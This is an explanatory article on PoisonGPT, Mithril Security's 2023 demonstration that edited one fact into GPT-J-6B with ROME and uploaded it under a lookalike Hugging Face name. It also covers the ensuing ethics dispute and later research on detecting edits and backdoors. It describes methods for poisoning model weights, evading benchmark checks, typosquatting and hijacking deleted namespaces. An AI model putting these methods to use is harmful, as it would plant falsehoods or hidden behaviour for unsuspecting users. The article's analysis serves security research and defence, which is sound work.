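# Reactions to PoisonGPT: Hugging Face's response, the ethics dispute and the debate over AI model supply chains

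## What Mithril Security did, and its case for doing it

In July 2023 Mithril Security, a start-up in Paris, published an altered language model that it called PoisonGPT. The company had changed a single fact in GPT-J-6B, a freely available model, and it put the result on the website Hugging Face under a name one letter away from that of the model's real maker, EleutherAI. It then described the exercise in a blog post and argued that people who use AI models cannot find out how those models were made. Hugging Face disabled the copy, and a dispute followed over whether Mithril had exposed a weakness or staged an advertisement.

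### The model, its maker and the hub

A language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a large body of text. GPT-J-6B has about six billion weights. EleutherAI, now a non-profit research institute with 15 full- and part-time staff, trained it on a text collection called the Pile and released it in 2021. According to EleutherAI's *GPT-J*, no larger model in the style of OpenAI's GPT-3 was publicly available at the time.

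GPT-J is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and alter its weights. EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy defended the release by arguing that such models are too simple in theory to keep from bad actors, and that open release would at least let researchers with few resources do safety work (InfoQ, 2021). EleutherAI licenses the *gpt-j-6b* weights under Apache 2.0, which permits modification and redistribution, so Mithril did not need to ask permission to edit them.

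The company Hugging Face runs a model hub, a website where people publish and download models. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, lists Hugging Face as the largest public hub. Each model's address combines the publisher's account name, called a namespace, with the model's name, as in EleutherAI/gpt-j-6b. When a developer uses that address in a line of code, the software downloads and loads the model's files.

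Firms use hubs because training a large model takes specialists and a lot of computing power. *Attacks on AI Models*, a later post by Huynh and Hardouin on Mithril's blog, uses the example of a bank that wants a chatbot for its customers. The bank's engineers download a model from a hub, train it further on the bank's own data and put it behind a chat window. The answers customers get then depend partly on weights that someone outside the bank produced. Security people call the whole set of such dependencies the model supply chain: the data, the training code, the weights, the hub and the software that loads the model.

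### The exercise

In *PoisonGPT*, the blog post that made the exercise public, Daniel Huynh and Jade Hardouin describe what Mithril did. Huynh was Mithril's chief executive and Hardouin its developer relations engineer, according to TechHQ's *Can zero-trust LLMs overcome poisoned generative AI?*

Mithril Security began by downloading GPT-J-6B from EleutherAI's repository and changing one fact in it with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME changes a chosen fact in a trained model by altering some of its weights, without training the model again. The technique came from academic research into where language models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) garbled the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored its internal states one at a time to see which ones brought that answer back. The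 decisive states were in the middle layers, at the last word or word fragment of the subject's name.

ROME therefore treats one weight matrix in one middle layer as a lookup table, in which a pattern representing the subject (the key) retrieves a pattern representing what the model has stored about it (the value). It computes a new value that makes the model give the desired answer, then changes the matrix so that the key retrieves this new value, while disturbing the table's other entries as little as possible. In the notation of *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), the matrix W becomes W + u·vᵀ, where u·vᵀ is the product of a single column of numbers and a single row (hence "rank one"). All weights outside that matrix stay the same.

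An editor has to supply only a sentence template, a subject and a new answer. Huynh and Hardouin used "first man who landed on the moon" as the subject and "Yuri Gagarin" as the answer. The correct answer is Neil Armstrong; Gagarin was the first human in space.

Meng and colleagues had already tested such edits on GPT-J itself, using 2,000 false facts. After an edit, the model rated the false answer above the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the prompt was reworded. The edits had small side effects. On prompts about closely related subjects, which an edit should leave alone, the model rated the true answer higher 83.0% of the time before editing and 78.9% after. These averages don't fully support Huynh and Hardouin's statement that the model stays accurate for every prompt except the target one. Edits also work in only one direction, so linking the moon landing to Gagarin does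 not by itself change what the model produces when a question starts from Gagarin. In their ethics section, Meng and colleagues warned that somebody could use direct editing to add malicious misinformation to a model.

To distribute the edited model, Mithril opened a Hugging Face account called "EleuterAI", without the "h", and uploaded the altered weights there as gpt-j-6B. Security researchers call this typosquatting, which means registering a name slightly different from a trusted one so that people mistake it for the original. Mithril put a notice on the page saying that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. But, as Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) pointed out, it did not disclose that the model had been rigged to give false information.

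The blog post gave the example of a school that wants a chatbot to teach history, hears good things about GPT-J-6B and downloads the wrong copy. When a student asks who first set foot on the moon, the model answers Yuri Gagarin. It then answers a question on another subject correctly, so nobody has much reason to suspect it. Readers could try this in an online demonstration.

Huynh and Hardouin also wanted to know whether a routine quality check would catch the change. They ran the original and the altered model on ToxiGen, a benchmark (a standard set of test items) that covers hate speech and other toxic language, and found a difference of 0.1% in accuracy. They reasoned that if the original met a hub's pass mark on such a test, the poisoned copy would too. ToxiGen does not test historical knowledge, which limits what can be concluded from the figure. MITRE places this comparison before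 the upload, but the commands that Huynh and Hardouin published for repeating it load the altered model from the "EleuterAI" address.

Only some of the dates are clear. Mithril Security kept a second copy of the model, *gpt-j-6B* (2023), under its own name, and the commit history shows that Huynh created the repository and added the weights on 2 July 2023. The company's account page lists two more repositories, last changed on 1 July. One is named "falcon-7b-backdoor", which suggests that the company had been trying the same idea on Falcon, another open model. The day of the "EleuterAI" upload is harder to establish because the page for EleuterAI's *gpt-j-6B* now shows only a notice that Hugging Face has disabled it. MITRE dates the exercise only to July 2023. The blog post was out by 10 July, when readers were sharing it on discussion forums. Huynh and Hardouin later added a note directing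 anyone who wanted to test the model to the copy under Mithril's name.

### The argument for a proof of origin

Mithril's case starts from the point that someone who downloads a model cannot verify how it was trained. The copy under Mithril Security's own name is 24.2 gigabytes, nearly all of it weights. Someone who opened the files would find numbers with no visible connection to the moon or to Gagarin, and could not tell which data and code had produced them. The publisher can describe the training in an accompanying document, but the reader has to take that description on trust. *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, an article Mithril co-wrote with the non-profit Future of Life Institute, raises the same worry about regulation: laws such as the EU's AI Act require detailed documentation, but no technical proof supports what a provider writes in it.

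An honest maker might respond by publishing everything, including data and code, so that a sceptic could repeat the training and compare the results. This kind of check can work for ordinary software, because a sceptic can often build a program from its source code and see whether it matches the one on offer. Huynh and Hardouin held that the check breaks down for large models. Repeating the training would often cost too much, and the original set-up may be extremely hard to reconstruct. The more serious problem is that even a sceptic with unlimited money would end up with different weights, because the graphics processors and the training software both introduce randomness. A mismatch with the published weights is therefore no evidence of tampering.

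The remaining check is to test how the model behaves, and the moon edit illustrates how that can fail. A benchmark is a finite list of questions, so a change to one fact shows up only if a question touches that fact, and an attacker who can read the list can pick a fact it leaves out. Raising the pass mark does not solve this, because harmless models also vary in their scores and a hub would end up rejecting some of them. Huynh and Hardouin described the trade-off between false alarms and misses as extremely hard to balance, and expected that the community would have to keep creating new benchmarks for every kind of malicious behaviour.

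If inspecting the weights, repeating the training and testing the behaviour all fail to show where a model came from, the evidence has to come from the training itself. Someone must record, while the model is being trained, which code and data produced the weights, in a form that outsiders can check later. This is what Mithril meant by a technical proof of provenance, or origin. The argument depends on ruling out every alternative, but a user who only wants the files that EleutherAI released could compare a suspect copy with EleutherAI's own, without knowing anything about the training. The argument is strongest for users who doubt the maker, or who want to know what went into a model that has no trusted original.

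Huynh and Hardouin supported their case by describing the harm a poisoned model could do. In *Attacks on AI Models* they compared it with prompt injection, in which a user words a request to trick a chatbot into breaking its instructions. They argued that if a bank's chatbot can only talk, prompt injection affects little beyond the attacker's own session, whereas a poisoned model reaches every customer and might recommend an investment that pays into the attacker's account. In their blog post on PoisonGPT, they wrote that a state or a well-funded group could push a poisoned model to the top of Hugging Face's public ranking and use it to plant security holes in computer code or to spread falsehoods on a scale that would shake democracies. The exercise tested none of these scenarios, which they extrapolated from how easily they had put one false fact into one model.

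Mithril conceded that the name trick, the weakest part of its demonstration, relies on a user mistakenly leaving out the "h" and is not difficult to defend against. It added that Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to EleutherAI's real namespace, so an outsider could not have replaced the genuine model. Mithril listed the impersonation as an optional step in its outline of the attack. Its argument about weights still stands, but one of its broader statements, that there is "no way to know where models come from", needs narrowing. Visitors to the hub can see which account published a model but not how the account's owner produced the weights, a gap Mithril proposed to close.

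### AICert

In the blog post, Huynh and Hardouin proposed a Mithril product as the remedy. AICert, an open-source tool that the company would "soon launch", would issue identity cards for AI models, each with a cryptographic proof that binds the model to a particular dataset and code. They linked the plan to a US government call for an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, data and software that make up an AI system.

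Mithril Security's product page, *AICert*, describes how this was to work. The maker of a model packages the training code, supplies the training data and runs the training on rented machines. These machines contain secure hardware such as a Trusted Platform Module, which can attest which software a computer has loaded, from start-up to the application. The maker then receives a certificate that links a hash of the weights (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file) to a hash of the training procedure. Users can check the certificate themselves.

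Such a certificate would establish where a model came from, but not that it is harmless. Mithril Security acknowledged in its documentation, *Welcome to AICert!*, that AICert does not audit the code or the data, so somebody still has to examine both for hidden threats. AICert was not yet available when the post appeared in July 2023, and Millet announced the first full version about a year later in *AICert v1.0*. Huynh and Hardouin invited readers to join a waiting list near the top of the post, before the account of the attack, and again at the end.

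## Hugging Face's removal of the model and the charge of deceptive marketing

Hugging Face disabled the "EleuterAI" repository in July 2023. Brigitte Tousignant, its head of communications, told Vice that "intentionally deceptive content goes against our content policy". Mithril's Huynh and Hardouin gave a different reason in a note added to their blog post, writing that Hugging Face had acted because Mithril publicly admitted that the model was malicious.

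Both explanations can be true, since Tousignant named the rule, while Huynh and Hardouin named the event that brought the model to the company's attention. Huynh and Hardouin's wording makes it sound as if Hugging Face had punished them for being candid, and it leaves out the borrowed name. But if they are right about the order of events, Hugging Face learned of the model from their own published admission, which a real attacker would not have made.

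### The rules, and the copy that stayed up

The notice that replaced the model's page, Hugging Face's *EleuterAI/gpt-j-6B*, cites a breach of the platform's terms of service and content guidelines without naming a clause. Hugging Face was plainly entitled to take the model down, because more than one clause of its *Terms of Service* (2022) fits the case. Those terms took effect on 15 September 2022 and probably still applied the following July. Content "must not be misleading or unlawful", and the company may remove anything at its sole discretion if it has a concern. Neither provision makes an exception for research or teaching. The terms also require account details, including the username, to be accurate.

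Hugging Face does not seem to have objected to the edit itself. It left up the copy that Mithril Security had uploaded under its own name. Anyone could still download that copy in March 2026, and the company's account page still listed it a month later. Huynh and Hardouin's online demonstration, on a page named "poisongpt", also stayed on the hub, although it no longer ran by May 2025. The blog post pointed to both, so a moderator who objected to the false fact could easily have found them.

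The surviving copy carries less warning than the disabled one did. Mithril never added a README, the file in which publishers on Hugging Face describe a model, so visitors see the name gpt-j-6B and no sign that the model gives the wrong answer about the moon landing. Hugging Face removed the copy that had a partial disclaimer and a borrowed name, but has left up the same model with no disclaimer under its editor's real name. This suggests that the false identity prompted the removal. The evidence is weak, since Hugging Face may never have reviewed the second copy.

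### What Hugging Face conceded and what it disputed

In her statement to Vice, which also addressed the removal, Tousignant agreed with Mithril that the provenance of models and data is a key issue and said that Hugging Face shared the aim of improving it. She accepted that current ways of examining models can miss critical aspects of their behaviour, as Mithril's ToxiGen comparison was meant to show. She said Hugging Face would be glad to host work on the problem.

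She disagreed with Mithril about what the exercise had shown. She said Mithril's framing served its goals "as an advertisement for their company". In her view, the real finding was that the public knows too little about training data. She argued that model makers should therefore document their data openly and link it to the model in a way others can verify.

This reading doesn't fit the case very well. EleutherAI had said which text collection it trained GPT-J on, and the false answer about Gagarin came from an edit Mithril made after training, so even a perfect description of the collection would not have revealed it. Tousignant's last demand, for a verifiable connection between data and model, comes closer to addressing the problem and resembles what Mithril was promising with AICert. The two companies disagreed less about the remedy than the word "advertisement" suggests.

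Tousignant added that Hugging Face's existing procedures were built to limit the reach of such an event, though she did not describe them in her statement. The repository had been downloaded only a little over 40 times, which is consistent with her claim. But a new account with a misspelt name and no following would be expected to get few downloads whatever the procedures were.

Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation* (2023), a summary that drew on an article in The Register, reported that a Hugging Face spokesperson agreed that AI models need closer scrutiny. The spokesperson recommended safer file formats, better documentation, user feedback and learning from past mistakes. Safer file formats protect against model files that run hidden code when loaded. They would not have affected the moon edit, which consists of ordinary weights with different values.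 User feedback could have exposed the edit if someone had asked about the moon landing, known the right answer and reported the wrong one.

### The charges against Mithril, and Huynh's replies

The ethical case against Mithril comes mainly from Tousignant's statement and Vice's accompanying reporting, and Huynh's defence comes from emails to Vice. Vice quoted nobody from EleutherAI, the organisation whose name Mithril had used.

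Mithril's use of that name is the hardest part of the exercise to defend. Huynh answered that people were "highly unlikely" to have dropped the "h" by accident and started using the model without knowing what it was. This is plausible as a claim about harm, but it considerably weakens Mithril's defence of the exercise, because the blog post's story of a school that deploys the wrong model depends on somebody making just that kind of mistake.

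Mithril did not need the lookalike name to make its technical point, since an edit to a model works the same way under any account. Mithril could also have run its benchmark without showing the model to the public, because Hugging Face offers private repositories that only the owner's organisation can see. By registering the name, Mithril did show that Hugging Face would let a stranger take it, but it could have shown this with an empty account.

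The disclaimer on the page is a partial defense against the charge of impersonation, but it left out the false fact. Huynh came closest to addressing this omission by saying that the model was "essentially the same as the original" apart from the moon landing. That is a reason to expect little harm, but it doesn't justify failing to disclose the change. A developer who copies the model's address into a program can also load the weights without ever seeing the disclaimer.

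This charge is valid because the reported experiment did not require secrecy. Huynh and Hardouin compared two models on a benchmark, and describing the edit in full at the top of the page would not have changed the scores. Secrecy might have been justified if Mithril had been studying whether users notice a poisoned model, because telling them would have spoiled the result, but Huynh and Hardouin reported no such study.

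Mithril also gave Hugging Face no warning. Huynh told Vice that the companies had exchanged several messages before the upload, but that Mithril had not mentioned its plan because this was "mostly an educational example with little impact". Security researchers who find a weakness usually tell the system's owner privately before they publish, so that the owner has time to respond. Huynh's reply misses the purpose of that custom, because the owner needs to know about the weakness even if the sample is harmless, and Mithril itself described this weakness as serious enough to threaten democracies.

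In Mithril's favour, Hugging Face could not have fixed the underlying problem in a few weeks, since neither company had a reliable way to find an edited fact in a model's weights. Hugging Face could still have looked for similar account names or agreed terms for a test with Mithril. The two companies were already in touch, so Mithril could have asked with one more message. Huynh later conceded that more coordination would have been useful, but the benefit he named was "to properly market our findings".

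Huynh has a better case on the downloads. He was "pretty sure" that the downloaders knew about the false fact and wanted to study it, and he thought it unlikely that anyone had used the model in a real product. He gave no evidence, but some of the circumstances support him. Readers who ran the published benchmark commands before the removal would have added to the count, and Mithril's own tests may have too. In *Need this model* (2023), a comment left on the disabled page that December, shrijayan asked where to get the model in order to test it. By then the model was well known, so the comment is weak evidence about who downloaded it in July.

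Huynh was probably right that nobody was harmed, but he could not have known this when he uploaded the model, and strangers bore the risk. Under Hugging Face's terms, people download other users' content at their own risk, so a school that had downloaded the wrong copy would have had little claim against the company.

The remaining charge is that Mithril staged a scare to sell its own solution. Vice reported that the company was "selling its own product", which is slightly too strong for July 2023, when its tool AICert had only a waiting list. But Mithril did build its publicity around pairing PoisonGPT with AICert. A year later, its blog page *AI supply chain* introduced the first full version of AICert with a reminder that Mithril had exposed the risk with PoisonGPT and had developed the tool to solve it. In the emails Vice quoted, Huynh did not deny the commercial purpose.

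The charge is therefore accurate, but it is less damaging than the others, because whether a model can carry a hidden falsehood does not depend on who profits from the warning. Mithril's commercial interest is still a good reason to check where its claims exceeded its evidence in ways that favored its product, such as in its statement that nobody can know where models come from.

### How the press presented it

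Reporters differed over how much weight to give the commercial motive. Vice called PoisonGPT a "proof-of-concept and promotional stunt". Its report is the fullest account of the dispute because it presents the arguments of both Hugging Face and Mithril.

KnowBe4, which sells security training, retold the Vice story for its customers in *An evil new AI disinformation attack called 'PoisonGPT'*. It wrote that the project was meant to raise awareness "(and to sell their product)" and introduced AICert with "here is the pitch", but concluded that Mithril had a good point and that users should be aware of it. Directly below, KnowBe4 invited readers to request a quote for its own training. Security firms often publicise a threat and offer a product in the same post, so by that standard Mithril's waiting list was unremarkable, unlike its lookalike account and undisclosed edit.

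Analytics India Magazine raised no ethical objection. It called the exercise a penetration test, which is a trial attack normally carried out with the system owner's consent, but Mithril did not have Hugging Face's consent. The article also wrongly reported that the altered model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, which was only the example Huynh and Hardouin had used to explain the editing method.

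The magazine focused mainly on what businesses should do next. It argued that provenance tools might help in the short term, but that companies would need managed services from trusted suppliers before they could rely on language models, and it pointed to Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and Google's Vertex AI. The operator of such a service chooses which models to offer, so a lookalike account would find it much harder to get a model listed. The article acknowledged that customers would have less choice, since Bedrock then had only a handful of models in each category, far fewer than Hugging Face. Its warning that outsiders can easily "hijack" open platforms overstates what happened, because Mithril never gained access to EleutherAI's account.

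TechHQ connected the exercise to fears about the 2024 US presidential election and suggested that Mithril's approach could protect voters if it lived up to expectations. Nobody outside Mithril could yet test AICert to see whether it did.

### The precedent of GPT-4chan

Hugging Face had faced a dispute over an altered GPT-J before. In the summer of 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained the model further on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the web forum 4chan, known for racism and conspiracy theories. He named the result GPT-4chan and published it on Hugging Face. He had also used it to post on the board through ten automated accounts, which made 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of everything posted there, according to *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*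 (Mellor, 2022).

Gorwa and Veale (2023) recount in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that Hugging Face had no content policy covering such a case. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on the model's public discussion page that he did not support the experiment but was willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added clearer disclaimers and disabled the features that let visitors try or deploy it with a click. The staff then blocked access completely. By then, Mellor reported, people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times.

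Kilcher had been open about what he was publishing and warned that the model was "quite vile", but Hugging Face blocked it because of what it produced and how he had used it. With PoisonGPT, the company had a written rule to cite and applied it to how the model was presented, while the weights stayed available elsewhere on the hub. This contrast does not prove that Hugging Face had become more lenient about content, because one wrong answer about the moon is much easier to tolerate than a model that writes hate speech.

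Kilcher defended GPT-4chan much as Huynh later defended his own model. Kilcher challenged his critics to name a concrete instance of harm, and Huynh argued that the consequences of his model were minor. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, raised a different objection, that Kilcher had used GPT-4chan to experiment on people without their consent or any oversight. Her criticism applies less strongly to Mithril, which sent no bots into anyone's conversations, but it would still cover any user who mistook the "EleuterAI" model for the real one and so became part of a demonstration without agreeing to it.

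Delangue also wrote that Hugging Face would probably have tried to discourage Kilcher from posting the model's output on 4chan if he had asked first. Because this comment was public, Mithril could have guessed a year later that Hugging Face would object to an impersonation too. That makes Mithril's silence harder to explain by the low stakes alone.

Hugging Face's enforcement has remained uneven. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others without safety filters remained. In July 2026, the hub held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored". As with PoisonGPT, the removed model was one that its publisher had presented in an objectionable way, although Hugging Face may also miss most of what its rules forbid on a hub of that size.

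## How much the demonstration proved

Mithril concluded from PoisonGPT that developers will download a model from an impostor, and that a model whose weights have been edited to change a fact will pass inspection. These conclusions need different evidence because either could be true without the other. An impostor can spread ordinary malware without altering the weights, and a reputable publisher can release a model it has tampered with.

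### The toxicity benchmark

Mithril supported its claim about inspection with one measurement, a 0.1% difference between the original and edited models on ToxiGen. Huynh and Hardouin cited it as an example of how evaluation can "hardly" detect changes made with ROME. But ToxiGen tests how a model handles toxic language, so the two models would probably have scored alike whether Mithril had changed one historical fact or several. The result does suggest that the edit had not damaged the model broadly, but it does not show whether a test of factual knowledge would have caught the change.

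Such a test would probably have missed it too if the tester looked only at the overall score. On a benchmark of 1,000 history questions with one about the moon landing, an edit that spoiled only that answer would lower accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, too little for any hub to reject a model. Side effects might lower the score a little more if many questions covered early spaceflight, since Meng and colleagues measured a loss of about four points on closely related subjects. Huynh and Hardouin were therefore probably right that a minimum benchmark score cannot stop a one-fact edit, but their experiment did not show it. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) came closer to showing it in *DisarmRAG*. They edited a search model that fetches documents for a chatbot and found that it stayed within 1% of the original on a standard search benchmark.

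Mithril also published little about how reliably the false answer appears. The instruction it gave to ROME used the phrase "first man who landed on the moon", while the sample question in the blog post asked about the first person to set foot there. The edit therefore carried over to at least one rewording, but Huynh and Hardouin didn't report how many others they tried or how many worked. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Yang and colleagues that edits succeed less often when people ask natural questions and the model answers in its own words. An edit that works only for some phrasings does less harm but is also easier for a tester to miss.

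### Looking for the edit with questions

In 2023, Gradient Defense repeated the exercise on GPT-2 medium, a much smaller model than GPT-J, and made it name the Argentine leader Perón as the first president of the United States. Gradient Defense pointed out that such edits work in only one direction.

Later research suggests why ROME leaves related facts unchanged. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask, which selects a subset of the weights in an edited matrix, to undo edits to many different facts. It reversed 80% of the edits in its training set and more than 70% of edits outside it. A single mask could hardly restore so many different answers if each edit had erased the old one. Holmov and colleagues concluded that ROME suppresses the original knowledge rather than overwriting it.

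A tester who suspects the moon answer can therefore ask what Neil Armstrong is famous for, or what Gagarin did in 1961, and look for contradictions. Unedited models also contradict themselves, so a contradiction justifies a closer look but doesn't prove tampering.

Gradient Defense proposed checking models against a fixed set of test questions. This would very likely have caught the moon edit, because any sensible list for a history chatbot includes the first moon landing, and a tester who knows the right answer doesn't need a copy of the original model.

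A tester must guess which fact the attacker changed, which is harder for obscure facts than for famous ones. A false statement about one company's finances might be worth a lot to somebody and still be something no tester thinks to check. Users can narrow the search by testing the model on what they plan to use it for. For example, a school can check the model's answers on its history syllabus, and a bank can check those on the products it recommends. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025), part of a widely used list of security risks for applications built on language models, gives similar advice and warns that publishers can tune a model to pass published benchmarks.

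### Looking for the edit in the weights

A tester who could find the edit in the weights would not have to guess. Mithril's claim that inspecting the weights fails to reveal an edit was stronger in July 2023 than it is now. Researchers have since recovered ROME edits from weights under laboratory conditions, including in GPT-J-6B, the model Mithril had edited.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* rejects earlier detection methods as "highly impractical" because they need a list of suspect facts. Its alternative relies on singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into a sum of simple terms:

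W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Here W′ is the edited matrix. Each term has the same column-times-row form as ROME's change, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest by their σ values. An edit has to be strong to override what the model learned in training, so the researchers expected it to appear among the first few terms. In GPT-J, the first term closely resembled the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 would mean identical directions).

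If the edit is contained in the strongest terms, deleting them should remove it. Deleting the first two brought back GPT-J's original answer for 73% of the edits. Deleting 14 brought it back for 80% and left the false answer in place for only about 2%. Someone can delete these terms without knowing what the false fact is.

The same operation can reveal whether anyone has edited the matrix. The researchers had GPT-J continue 100 unrelated passages, each with between zero and 15 terms deleted from the matrix. It produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage with the original weights and 2.46 with edited weights. In another experiment, they trained the model to name the planted answer from the edited matrix alone. It succeeded 97.6% of the time, and 94.4% for kinds of fact absent from that training.

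A method like this might have recovered "Yuri Gagarin" from Mithril's file. But in the main experiments, the tester already knows which matrix the editor changed. Someone who had just downloaded GPT-J would have to search layer by layer, and each extra layer would add another chance of a false alarm. The average of 2.46 against 1.37 also doesn't show how often the test would flag an unedited model, which a hub screening huge numbers of uploads would need to know before relying on the test.

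Most other research on detection deals with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A one-fact edit resembles a backdoor whose trigger is the subject of the fact, so this research is relevant to PoisonGPT, though its results may not apply to it. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive figure, 100% accuracy in separating poisoned LoRA adapters from clean ones in three model families. LoRA adapters are small add-on files that modify a larger model. The researchers reduced each adapter to 20 numbers describing its weights, then used a simple classifier to sort them. Poisoning is easier to detect in an adapter than in PoisonGPT, because an adapter contains only the modification, whereas Mithril had merged its edit into six billion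 other weights.

Full models are harder to scan. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner on 22 models, five of them backdoored. It labelled four of the five "backdoored" and labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. The "backdoored" label produced no false alarms in this small set, but a cautious user most wants to know that a model is clean, and the scanner could not clear any of the 17.

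Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, one of them GPT-2 medium. An attacker who knew the method and trained against it could keep the trigger from ranking first, although traces remained in the weights. Attackers can train against any published detector, much as they can against any published list of test questions.

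*ToxScreen* (2026) collects roughly 800 backdoored models, from one billion to 70 billion weights, so that researchers can compare detectors on the same models. Some of these models deviate strongly on truthfulness benchmarks, so ordinary tests can detect clumsy poisoning if the tester picks the right ones. However, the attacks in the collection steer a model's opinions or weaken its safeguards, and none of the four categories involves altering a single fact.

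### Whether people download impostors

The 40-odd downloads of the "EleuterAI" model are poor evidence that the name fooled anyone, because Huynh himself told Vice that the downloaders probably knew what they were getting.

Better evidence that people mistake fake accounts for real ones came a month later. MITRE records an August 2023 exercise in which a security researcher known as threlfall_hax registered Hugging Face accounts in the names of real companies. Employees took the accounts for official ones, asked to join and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read or replace. But they were looking for their own employer's page, which is different from downloading another organization's model without noticing a letter missing from the organization's name.

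Academic researchers had little evidence at first. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name models, identified no typosquatting incident on Hugging Face, although it cites work from as late as 2024. The researchers either missed PoisonGPT or did not count it because it was staged. They expected the problem to spread from ordinary software, where attackers have long used misspelt package names to distribute malware. They also warned that name checkers built for software packages would miss some impostor models.

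By 2025 researchers had compared 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with the 100 most downloaded ones and identified 1,574 possible cases of squatting, the use of lookalike names. Only 10.4% of those models, or about 160, had suspicious or harmful characteristics. Among 127,011 organisation accounts, 302 had names that fitted a squatting pattern, and 4.8% of those, or about 15, showed explicit malicious intent. These counts don't measure how many people the names deceived.

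The download count of a fake OpenAI repository in May 2026 does not reliably supply that missing number, because it was probably inflated. The repository, published under an account called "Open-OSS", used the name of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. The AI security company HiddenLayer found it at the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes these numbers as "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two machine-made patterns. heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* likewise reports that the attackers probably generated some of the downloads themselves to climb the ranking.

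Nobody has published a count of the victims. The malware collected passwords and other credentials, but it worked only on Windows and only if the user ran a script after downloading the files, as the instructions on the page recommended. The case still supports the claim about impostors better than PoisonGPT does, because real criminals thought a borrowed identity worth the effort, and they reached first place on a major hub's popularity list before anyone removed them. Manipulating that list was presumably much easier than topping the ranking of model quality that Huynh and Hardouin had in mind.

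The case does not support the claim about weights, because the malware was in the script and inspecting the weights would not have found it. The other malicious uploads that security firms have reported do not support the claim either. The Next Web (2026) describes hundreds of models on Hugging Face that can run code on the computer of anyone who loads them, and none of its examples involves an altered fact. Criminals have an obvious reason to prefer code, because they can profit from a stolen password immediately. Code attacks may also be overrepresented in the reports, since scanners look for code and a subtle change to one fact could go unreported for a long time.

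Some impersonation works even if the user makes no mistake. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. Software that still uses the old address then fetches whatever the new owner has put there. If the original owner had moved a model to another account, Hugging Face redirected the old address to the model's new one, so users had no sign that the old name was free until somebody took it.

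Unit 42 tried this on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. It found models in their catalogues whose original accounts no longer existed, registered the vacant names and uploaded its own models. When it deployed those models through the catalogues, it gained access to the cloud environment that ran them. It also found thousands of open-source projects with the same weakness. Google began daily scans for orphaned models after Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025.

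These findings weaken two reassurances from 2023. Huynh and Hardouin wrote that there was "no need to worry" about unauthorised uploads to a real namespace, but that is true only while the owner keeps the account. Analytics India Magazine recommended managed services such as Vertex AI as safer than open hubs, but those services were passing on models from Hugging Face. Unit 42's test models and the 2026 fake carried code, but an attacker could deliver edited weights by the same route. That would be a much more serious threat than PoisonGPT's misspelled account name, which left the "h" out of EleutherAI.

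### How PoisonGPT entered the reference works

MITRE created its PoisonGPT entry on 30 October 2023 and still included it in the July 2026 edition of its catalogue. It classifies the case as an "exercise", a label it also gives to other researchers' demonstrations, and reserves "incident" for attacks by real adversaries. MITRE is suitably careful about harm, saying only that users "could have" downloaded the model and built it into their products. It is less careful about the benchmark. It infers from the ToxiGen result that the altered model is as effective as the original and that its behaviour can be difficult to detect. The behaviour may be difficult to detect, but a toxicity score cannot establish that.

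OWASP's 2025 list goes further, calling PoisonGPT "an actual attack" that worked by "bypassing Hugging Face safety features". The record doesn't support this description. Mithril edited the weights before uploading them, and it did not bypass the one control that Huynh and Hardouin described, which restricted uploads to EleutherAI's real namespace. They wrote only that one "could imagine" Hugging Face testing the model's behaviour. Hugging Face also left up the copy that Mithril Security had published under its own name, which fits the view that the platform had no check for altered facts. The apparent lack of such a check is more worrying than the bypass OWASP describes.

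OWASP's reference work gives "lobotomisation" as another name for ROME. The term probably comes from the headline of Mithril's blog post, which called the model "lobotomized", and its use shows how closely OWASP followed the company's account.

Journalists added further errors. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown*, an introduction to OWASP's list for security professionals, turns one false fact into "false historical facts" and one toxicity test into "benchmarks". It also says there were "no red flags", although the page carried a notice that this was not the real EleutherAI. Barracuda, a security company, wrote in 2025 that Mithril had taught the model a falsehood about the Eiffel Tower, the same mistake Analytics India Magazine made two years earlier.

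SC Media's claim that "the industry barely blinked" is wrong as a statement about attention. Hugging Face disabled the repository and responded in public, several news outlets covered the dispute, and MITRE had an entry within four months. The risk list that SC Media was writing about also cites PoisonGPT. The claim is easier to defend as a complaint about practice, since the article goes on to quote OWASP's warning that most publishers still release models without cryptographic signatures.

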